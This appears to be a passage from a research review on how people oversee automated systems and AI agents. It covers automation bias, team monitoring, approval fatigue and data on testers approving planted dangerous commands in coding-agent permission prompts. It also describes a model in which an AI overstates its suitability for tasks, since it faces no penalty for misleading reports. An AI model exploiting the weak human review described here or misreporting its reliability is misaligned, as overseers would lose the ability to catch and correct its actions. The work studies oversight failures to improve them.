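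People may also prefer to stay in charge even when they could hand over completely. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI advisor that suggested offers, one with a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with a delegate that could act for them. All three used the same language model, which bargained better than people did. About 44% of the players preferred the advisor and only 19% the delegate, but the delegate was the only one that significantly raised a group's total gains. Players often changed or ignored good suggestions from the advisor and the coach.

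Much of the benefit of using a delegate went to the other players, and there was only suggestive evidence that it helped the player who used it. A player concerned with their own earnings could reasonably have chosen the advisor, so the 44% does not show that players knowingly gave up earnings for control.

One way to distinguish wanting control from doubting accuracy would be to have an accountant, whom the shop owner considers a better judge of receipts, review the agent's work for free. An owner who only doubts the agent's accuracy should be satisfied, but one who values control would still want to approve the return. That owner would also have little use for a list of the agent's actions that arrived after the return was filed, since there would be nothing left to decide.

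### Having to answer for the outcome

Suppose the accountant has to sign the return. She may think the agent sorts receipts more accurately than she does, but if an inspector asks why a laptop appears under travel expenses, it won't be enough to say that the agent put it there. Checking the agent's work helps her explain the return and show that she took reasonable care, even when she finds nothing to correct.

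People who expect to answer for their work may also watch more carefully. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task that involved tracking a target and watching gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They still missed an average of 2.4 of the six events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.2. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

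Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors well, because the students underestimated the aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, and they still didn't look at the gauges often enough.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 2000 on whether accountability reduces such errors, which they called automation bias. Participants who were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than participants who weren't accountable. The automation was the same for everyone, so the improvement probably didn't come from a lower opinion of it. The result is evidence that accountability changes monitoring, but the experiment didn't test whether accountable people also wanted better ways to monitor.

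Accountability may work only if people feel it. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) linked the benefit of accountability to whether people felt accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested professional pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias*. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

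The researchers found this second result only when they looked through the data afterwards, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots check their instruments. Conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. Pilots may also already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can't add much to that feeling, whereas students have little at stake in a simulation until someone asks them to account for their performance.

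### Blame without control

People who supervise automation may be held responsible for failures they could hardly have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as intended but then jammed, which let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for those valves and no direct reading of the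 water level in one of the main tanks. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation leaves out the people who shaped their choices. Designers had built a control room that didn't show operators the state of the plant. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with blocked filters and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

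Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where the pilots had to fly the aircraft through a computer that controlled it for them. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose whole job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing.

Elish chose these famous accidents because they illustrate the argument, so they don't show how often supervisors take the blame instead of manufacturers or managers. They do show that a job title can make someone responsible for a system without giving them much control over it. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI in management, makes a related point using economists' distinction between formal and real authority. A manager who signs off on a decision has formal authority, but if an AI system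 chose which options the manager would see and how to describe them, it may have much of the real authority.

People who could be blamed for a system's mistakes have a reason to want proper oversight, with enough information to understand what the system is doing and enough time to stop it. They also have a reason to refuse a monitoring role that doesn't give them these. A clerk who has five seconds to approve each tax form can't catch many errors but could be blamed for any that get through. That clerk might prefer not to monitor the system at all, which a manager could easily mistake for confidence in it.

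Some people would rather give responsibility away. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% used ChatGPT, and they gave the stranger significantly less money than the others did. The researchers suggest that involving an AI made selfishness feel less bad. People who already planned to keep more may also have been more likely to use it. Either way, someone who hopes a system will take the blame has a reason not to monitor it closely.

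An experimenter could distinguish responsibility from a lack of trust by varying who has to answer for a decision while keeping the system the same. But a person who is liable for a mistake also stands to lose more money from it, which gives them a financial reason to check the work. Suppose the shop owner has insurance that covers any tax penalty in full but must still explain the return to the inspector. If the owner wants to look at the agent's work in this case, but not when the software company has to explain the return, responsibility is the likely motive.

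### Rare failures and the system's aims

A good record is even weaker evidence about rare disasters than about ordinary errors. An agent that makes a catastrophic mistake in one job out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 jobs without one.

If the mistake costs $20,000, it adds an average of $2 to the cost of each job. A check that costs $3 and always catches the mistake would lose the owner $1 per job on average. But if a $20,000 loss would bankrupt the owner, paying for the check might still be sensible. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although the average customer pays more in premiums than they get back.

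Concern about a system's aims is different because a failure may not be accidental. A tax agent might sort every receipt correctly but recommend its developer's own accounting package when a cheaper one would do. Checking every receipt wouldn't reveal this to the owner. *Behavioural feasible set* summarizes the economic theory that delegation saves attention but becomes risky when the two sides have different objectives and one side's behaviour is hard to monitor.

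*Delegation and Oversight* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI product and its user, whose interests differ only in part. The AI has more information than its user about how reliable it will be on a task, and it reports whether it should take the task on. Both benefit if it does the task well, but the AI's payoff doesn't include what the user gives up by not keeping control. The AI gains nothing from an unfavourable report and faces no penalty for a misleading one.

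Suppose the owner gets $30 of value from filling in a form by hand, $45 from delegating an easy form to the agent, and $10 from delegating a difficult one. The owner should delegate only the easy form. If the agent's payoff is positive whenever its work has some value, it will accept both. In the model's terms, the difficult form falls in the disagreement region, where the AI prefers delegation and a fully informed user wouldn't. The owner can't tell from the agent's report whether a form is easy or difficult, and so has a reason to want another source of information even if most forms are easy.

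Real AI systems don't necessarily behave as if they had such payoffs, but a developer who earns money whenever customers use an agent has a similar incentive to make it accept too many tasks.

Worry about rare failures is easy to separate from a lack of trust. If the owner could reverse any of the agent's actions, or had insurance against a large loss, they should feel less need to check, even if their opinion of the agent stayed the same. Worry about aims is harder to separate, because under Lee and See's definition a person who doubts that a system serves their goals trusts it less. That person may still trust the system's performance. Another thousand correctly sorted receipts would reassure someone who doubts the agent's accuracy, but should do little for someone who suspects its developer. Someone who suspects the developer would be much more worried to learn that it earns a commission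 on accounting software than someone who only doubts the agent's accuracy.

### What users want when they delegate

Most of the support for the motives described so far comes from experiments and theory. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI to describe in their own words how they would want an AI system to do various tasks. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas, such as travel, personal finance and mental health.

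Many people wanted the system to do most of the work but leave them the important decisions. One person wanted it to schedule appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted a system to work on its own but submit major changes for review. A third wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then prove that it had done so. This is a request for monitoring rather than control, because the proof comes after the subscription has been cancelled.

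Explicit requests like these were fairly uncommon. People asked for review, approval or the final decision in 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers, and for sources, reasons or proof in 3.3%. They asked the system to carry out the task itself in 48%, and wanted it to help or work alongside them in 66% (an answer could count in several categories). The true share of people who want oversight is probably higher than 8.8%, since respondents weren't asked about it directly and people often leave out what they take for granted. People who wanted no AI involvement in a task weren't asked the question.

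The ratings in the same survey suggest that people can want to delegate a task and still want to stay involved in it. People who rated their trust in an AI agent one point higher on a five-point scale rated how much of the task they wanted it to do about half a point higher. But after controlling for trust and other factors, how much collaboration people thought a task needed had almost no relation to how much of it they wanted to automate. This resembles what Merritt and colleagues found with their complacency scale, where people's interest in delegating was only weakly related to whether they thought they should pay attention. The comparison is inexact because a person can collaborate with a system by giving it information without ever checking its work.

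Some people wanted to keep a task for reasons unrelated to how well the AI would do it. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even when the analysis held trust constant. The effect was small, at less than a tenth of a point for each point of worry. Concern about privacy, which is partly a concern about whose interests a system serves, had no clear effect of its own. But if worry about personal data makes people trust an agent less, an analysis that holds trust constant will not show that effect.

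*If AI Can Do It, It Should* reports on 17 science and engineering students who explained their choices about 28 tasks. They were happy to hand over repetitive data work to AI but resisted giving up personal and socially meaningful tasks, and had mixed feelings about high-stakes areas such as health. Because the students were few and had similar backgrounds, the study is more useful for showing the range of reasons than for estimating how common each one is.

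People's stated wishes also don't show their motives. The person who wants to approve appointments may enjoy running their own calendar, may have to apologize to a client if the time is wrong, or may expect the agent to make mistakes. Wheeler and colleagues asked how people wanted the system to work, not why. Researchers could follow up by asking whether people would still want to approve appointments if the agent could cancel any of them without cost or embarrassment. Those who still did would probably be interested in control, and the rest would mainly be trying to avoid the consequences of a bad booking.

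## Monitoring between teammates, human and AI

Colleagues often check each other's work because they want to help. A nurse may check another nurse's dose calculation before an injection, and both may see this as ordinary teamwork. Some research on teams suggests that trust makes people watch each other more, but one well-known study found the opposite.

### Watching in order to help

In *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (2005), Salas, Sims and Burke reviewed two decades of research and identified five main components of teamwork. One is mutual performance monitoring, which means keeping track of teammates' work while doing one's own, to catch mistakes and lapses. Another is backup behaviour, which means helping a teammate after noticing a problem, by giving advice, assisting with the task or taking it over.

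Salas and colleagues propose that monitoring improves a team's results through backup behaviour. Noticing a colleague's error helps the team only if someone acts on it. Monitoring is useful because people make more errors when overloaded and are often unaware of their own errors.

How teammates monitor each other depends on the task. On an assembly line, a worker can inspect the part that arrives from the previous step and find a loose screw. Furniture movers work side by side, so they can see when one of them is getting tired and give that person lighter boxes. Someone who helps a colleague leaves other work undone, so the team can end up worse off if the colleague didn't need the help.

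In this model, teammates without trust waste time inspecting each other instead of working together. But monitoring meant to help also requires trust, because teammates who lack it may think someone is checking up on them and resent the feedback. The model therefore predicts that mutual monitoring works only in teams with a climate of trust and a shared understanding of the task. A suspicious team might check more than a trusting one and still benefit less.

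These are proposals based on earlier research, and Salas and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to test. If nobody makes a mistake, an observer can't easily tell an attentive colleague from an inattentive one.

### Two studies that disagree

In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Claus Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students, who worked together for four months and then filled in questionnaires about their teams. Teams with more trust monitored less. More trust went with better performance in teams whose members had little individual autonomy (freedom to decide how to do their own part of the work), but with worse performance in teams whose members had a lot.

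Langfred's explanation is that people who trust each other are reluctant to check each other's work. This does little harm if they work closely together, because they see most of what the others do. If they work separately, a mistake can go unnoticed until they combine their parts. Langfred concludes that all teams need some monitoring, according to *Too much trust could actually be bad for business, study finds*, a summary from Langfred's university, WashU.

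In *How Does Trust Affect the Performance of Ongoing Teams?*, De Jong and Elfring (2010) studied tax consultants in long-running teams. They tested whether trust improves performance through monitoring, effort and reflexivity (how much a team discusses its goals and methods). They found support for monitoring and effort, but not for reflexivity.

The effect of trust on performance through monitoring is the product of two relationships. If each extra point of trust goes with half a point more monitoring, and each extra point of monitoring goes with 0.4 points better performance, then monitoring adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of performance for each point of trust. If each extra point of trust instead goes with half a point less monitoring, the effect is −0.2 points. Both studies are compatible with the idea that monitoring helps teams, but their results differ on whether trusting teams monitor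 more.

Teams whose members trust each other tend to perform better. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 112 studies covering 7,763 teams, de Jong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between trust and performance. If we picked pairs of teams at random, the more trusting team would also perform better in about 60% of them (again assuming bell curves). A correlation of this size still allows for many teams in which trust does harm, such as Langfred's student teams whose members had a lot of autonomy.

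### What could reconcile them

The two groups were in very different situations. Students who have known each other for a few months may worry that checking a classmate's work will seem rude. In a tax practice, reviewing a colleague's return is probably a normal part of the job rather than a sign of suspicion. De Jong and Elfring also contrast their findings with research on short-term teams.

Langfred's students may also have lost trust because of what they found when they monitored. If one member did very little work, the others may have trusted the team less and started checking more. Checking can itself damage trust, as Mayer and colleagues described for supervisors and *Trust then talk or talk then trust?* notes for groups. Any of these processes would link high trust to less monitoring, even if trust had no effect on monitoring. But they don't easily explain why trusting teams with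 high autonomy performed worse, because success usually makes people trust their teammates more.

Who does the monitoring may also matter. *Monitoring and Trust in Virtual Teams* examined 57 remote teams. Trust based on emotional ties was associated with better performance when members did a lot of monitoring themselves, but with worse performance when outsiders did a lot of it. This fits the distinction between helping a colleague and checking up on one, but managers may also send outsiders to monitor teams that are already in trouble.

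Team averages can hide differences between members. A four-person team averages 4 on a seven-point trust scale whether everyone answers 4 or two people answer 7 and two answer 1. In 2012, Bart de Jong and Kurt Dirks reported two studies in which the relationships between average trust, average monitoring and team performance depended on how much members differed in their trust and monitoring.

Some measures of trust already include monitoring, so they cannot be used to test how the two are related. Costa (2003), in *Work team trust and effectiveness*, surveyed 395 people in 112 Dutch social care teams and treated a lack of monitoring as one component of trust, so a team that checks its work more scores lower on trust by definition. The reliance intentions scale has the same problem.

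The most plausible way to reconcile the two studies is that trust discourages checks a colleague might find insulting but makes people more comfortable with checks everyone accepts. Comparing the studies can't confirm this, because the students and the consultants differed in too many ways.

### Depending on an AI teammate

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw argue in their work on interdependence that teammates need to be able to influence each other because each depends on what the other does. They call this directability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, draws on their work to argue that people need to be able to direct an AI system as well as have its actions explained, and that it may need to be able to direct them.

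Suppose the shop owner sees that the agent has listed a laptop as a travel expense and corrects it, and the agent then applies the correction to similar purchases. Later the agent asks whether a restaurant bill was for business, and the owner looks it up. Each has influenced the other's work, and the owner could correct the agent only after seeing what it had done. In this account, working with an AI teammate involves both relying on it and watching it. But this is an argument about what good teamwork requires, and people may not behave that way.

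The National Academies committee also thinks that research on trust in machines has focused too much on whether people rely on or comply with them. It recommends measuring cooperation, for example whether one teammate helps another to its own disadvantage. Such a measure would be closer to backup behaviour than a count of how often people accept an AI system's answers.

Relying on an AI system can make sense even when it does a task worse than the person would, because the person can then attend to something more important. The National Academies report uses this to show that reliance depends on more than accuracy. Constant monitoring would use up much of the attention the person had saved, so a teammate who watches an AI system has to choose what to watch, just as members of a human team do.

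### Offence, unfamiliar failures and speed

If Langfred's students held back from monitoring each other partly out of politeness, that reason should largely disappear with an AI teammate, which takes no offence at being checked. Trust could still reduce monitoring, because people who expect fewer mistakes have less reason to look for them. The link between trust and monitoring may therefore be weaker with AI than among human colleagues.

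People probably don't feel that they owe an AI system much politeness. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to imagine a workday with an AI system described as either a tool or a teammate, then rate the system from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 31 among people given the teammate description and 28 among those given the tool description, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants only imagined the work, and the researchers didn't measure monitoring.

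To test whether politeness discourages people from checking a colleague's work, researchers could ask people to use a report written by either a colleague or an AI system they consider equally accurate. Some people would know that the author could see their checks, and others would know that their checks were private. If politeness matters, people should check the colleague's report more when their checks are private, but privacy should make little difference to how much they check the AI system's report.

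In mutual monitoring, an AI teammate would also check the person's work. An employee might resent this, especially if a manager could read the results, and might then see the AI system as the manager's inspector instead of a teammate.

AI systems may also fail in ways people wouldn't expect from a colleague. In the model of Salas and colleagues, the movers can see that someone is exhausted and likely to drop a box. An AI agent shows no such signs of strain. It may read a crumpled handwritten receipt perfectly and then record a refund as a purchase. The National Academies committee warns about situations that differ from those an AI system was trained for. The system's good record may no longer be a useful guide there, and the owner may not be able to predict its mistakes from experience with human bookkeepers.

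However, an AI system may have more information than the person watching it, so a good but unfamiliar decision can look like a mistake. The National Academies committee notes that people may distrust a system for this reason even when it performs well. More monitoring helps here only if it shows the person the information the system had.

Speed is a more basic obstacle. Suppose the agent sorts one receipt a second and the owner needs 20 seconds to check one. When the agent finishes all 600, the owner will have checked at most 30, or 5%. The owner can slow the agent down, check a selection or inspect the finished work. The owner's job is therefore more like that of the assembly-line worker, who inspects what arrives from the previous step, than that of the movers, who can help each other at any moment. People who supervise coding agents face the same difficulty.

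### Experiments with AI teammates

Some experiments record monitoring directly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) studied 241 people who played Hanabi with several AI agents. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The researchers told participants to click a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, and explained that clicking wouldn't change what the partner did.

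The button measures monitoring without control, which helps separate the two. But a click shows only that someone noticed a move and disliked it. A player who never clicks may have watched and approved of every move, or may have stopped paying attention. The researchers asked for the clicks, so the experiment can't show how much people would have monitored by choice. Some of the moves people questioned may also have been good, because a player's partner can see cards that the player can't.

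Participants had more choice in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. They worked with a simulated autonomous system that classified satellite data by whether it showed troops. They could accept a classification or review it by looking at three pieces of satellite data and how confident the system was. Participants weren't told that the system was right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other.

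Choosing to review is clearly monitoring, but it would be a poor measure of distrust on its own. The less reliable system makes about twice as many mistakes, so a review of its work is worth about twice as much under the checking rule. The researchers also set the error rates, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with the unfamiliar failures of a real system.

Backup behaviour is harder to record, since a researcher has to identify when one teammate's action helped the other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) did this in a game where a person and an AI partner deliver soup. It measured interdependence, or how much the players' actions depended on each other, and asked people questions such as whether their partner was working with them. The behavioural data showed that the teams didn't use cooperative strategies. Players can deliver plenty of soup by working separately, so neither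 a good score nor a favourable opinion of the partner shows that they helped each other.

The AI partners in the card and soup games were real programs, but they played by fixed rules in small artificial worlds. Other experiments, such as Bhatti and colleagues' study with its scripted "AI" pilot, use no AI. Such experiments let researchers control exactly when the teammate fails. They can show how people treat something they believe to be an AI system, but not whether people would notice an actual AI system's mistakes or keep up with its speed.

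Trust in an AI teammate can also change without a clear effect on the team. In *When robots reshape teams*, mission commanders in a search-and-rescue task trusted a navigator less when the team included a robot than when everyone was human (d = 0.69, a fairly large difference). But their trust in the whole team didn't clearly change, and neither did their reported workload. Teams found an average of 4.2 victims with the robot and 4.7 without it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The workload result is only indirect evidence about monitoring, but the commanders might have reported a higher workload if they had watched the robot much more closely.

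An AI teammate could do some of the monitoring itself by detecting when it needs help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an experiment in which people worked with two equally accurate image classifiers, one of which had learned to assess whether it could do the task. The researchers expected people to trust this classifier more and to decide better when to rely on it, because it could ask for help at the right times.

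Such requests could greatly reduce the work of monitoring. Suppose the shop owner's agent puts 12 of the 600 receipts in the wrong category and asks for help with 30, including nine of the 12. The owner can find three quarters of the mistakes by checking 5% of the receipts. The other three mistakes are among the 570 receipts the agent didn't ask about, which the owner is least likely to check.

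## Why people miss errors they are meant to catch

People who want to catch a system's errors, and have the means to, still miss many of them. Some have stopped looking, while others look at a mistake and don't notice it. Both happen to experts and to people supervising AI agents.

### How monitoring decays

Suppose the shop owner's agent asks for permission before every action that could change or delete files. It makes 50 requests a day, and one in 500 would do damage if approved. The owner plans to spend 20 seconds reading each one.

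A harmful request arrives about once every ten working days, after nearly three hours of reading. The reading may be worthwhile if the damage would be serious, but the owner sees no evidence of that. For 499 out of 500 requests, the owner clicks the same button whether they read carefully or not at all. On most days, an owner who skips the reading saves 17 minutes and loses nothing. Even after approving a harmful request, the owner may not notice the mistake at the time, for example if the agent deletes a folder that nobody opens until spring.

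Other tasks compete for the owner's attention. The agent carries on as usual when the owner doesn't read its requests, whereas a customer on the phone would notice the inattention at once. The owner starts reading only the first few words of each request, which is usually enough because most requests resemble earlier ones. After several hundred approvals, the owner may click to approve as soon as the box appears. Psychologists use the term habituation for this weakening response to a repeated signal.

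A business owner who approves an AI system's request while talking to a customer hasn't looked at it. Another owner might read a command for deleting old receipts without noticing that it also covers this year's folder. Fewer interruptions might help the first owner, but the second needs a clearer request or more knowledge of commands. Someone reading a record of clicks can't tell which problem occurred, because both owners clicked "approve".

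### Simulated cockpits and control rooms

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on how monitoring declines. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

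After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine changed in reliability. Perhaps the changes gave the second group a reason to keep checking how well the routine was working.

People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them mainly when they had other tasks. Moray and Inagaki's argument about complacency implies that some of these misses may have been unavoidable for anyone dividing their attention between three tasks.

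In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley wrote that the factors that affect monitoring include workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. The blue path in the maze experiments illustrates the last factor.

If a long run of success makes people less watchful, showing them some failures during training might help. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others were only told that the aid might fail.

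People who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the alarms better and made fewer omission errors (overlooking a problem that the aid doesn't announce). But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they made just as many commission errors (acting on wrong advice). They seem to have learned only that the alarms could fail. Similarly, a shop owner who discovers that the agent skipped a receipt may start counting receipts but not check their categories. But with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on how people treated the diagnoses.

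Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains both mainly in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone busy with other work may never collect the information that contradicts the automation, or may look at it too inattentively to notice the contradiction.

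The review found complacency and automation bias among both beginners and experts. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Training did reduce omission errors in the experiment with missed alarms, and holding people accountable reduced automation bias in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but neither eliminated the errors.

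### Looking without noticing

The best recent evidence on people missing errors when they check an AI agent's work comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to do six short tasks using a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made a required set of automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

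One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got with each:

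| What the participant did | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| **Made no check beyond the required one** | 6 |
| **Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example** | 23 |
| **Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one** | 5 |
| **Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it** | 5 |
| **Recognized the defect but didn't fix it** | 4 |
| **Fixed the defect** | 28 |

In 33 of the 43 failures, people made an extra check and still didn't notice the defect. Only six failures involved no extra check. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures.

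People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged oversight by how busy people looked could easily favour those who missed defects.

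Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although they made extra checks about as often as before. They improved by choosing more relevant checks and interpreting the results better. Growing familiarity with this kind of task may also have helped.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Because those 11 tasks came from only six people, this is weak evidence that a single success can undo the effect.

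Looking at evidence can even lead people away from a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions on their own. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

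When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These physicians had examined the evidence, so a failure to check it doesn't explain their errors. But the assistant's wrong answers may have seemed best supported on the hardest questions, where physicians would have been least sure of themselves anyway.

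Wrong advice can greatly reduce experts' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

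In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure isn't comparable with the much higher ones for radiologists, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

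Some experiments probably exaggerate the problem because participants have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists' results suggest that experts can show automation bias even in familiar work.

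People may also notice an error and leave it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. They may have looked less carefully, or seen the errors and decided they weren't worth fixing. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

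### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before acting, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires, because people get less practice at the task and at thinking critically about it. Their paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test this directly.

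Surveys suggest that people often approve requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 people who work with software how they handle an agent's permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

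About 77% of respondents looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible under the checking rule, but it works only if people can recognize dangerous requests before looking closely.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code inside the script to run. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effects clear. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

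People can also check one part of an agent's work carefully and not another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code isn't enough, because an agent can delete a file or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it writes.

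Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

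Supervising agents can be demanding, so laziness probably isn't the only reason people miss errors. Half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. Someone who has spent an hour trying to understand code they didn't write may have little attention left for a permission prompt.

### Anthropic's permission prompts

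The largest set of figures on approval comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests. Two are dangerous, and 28 are unwanted for other reasons, such as running a slow, unnecessary test. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would have about a 94% chance of approving both dangerous ones. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

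Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. People also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, and a plan is easy to change before the work begins. Still, a plan may give users more to think about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while a bare single-line command gives much less.

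To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured.

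Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue during the session can explain only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may already have had a habit of approving commands, or may not have understood this one.

An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The table compares its decisions with those of the testers:

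| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the automated check rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone.

These results may not apply to developers working on their own projects, who might be more careful with their files. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. If those who clicked fastest were more likely to see the command late, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers.

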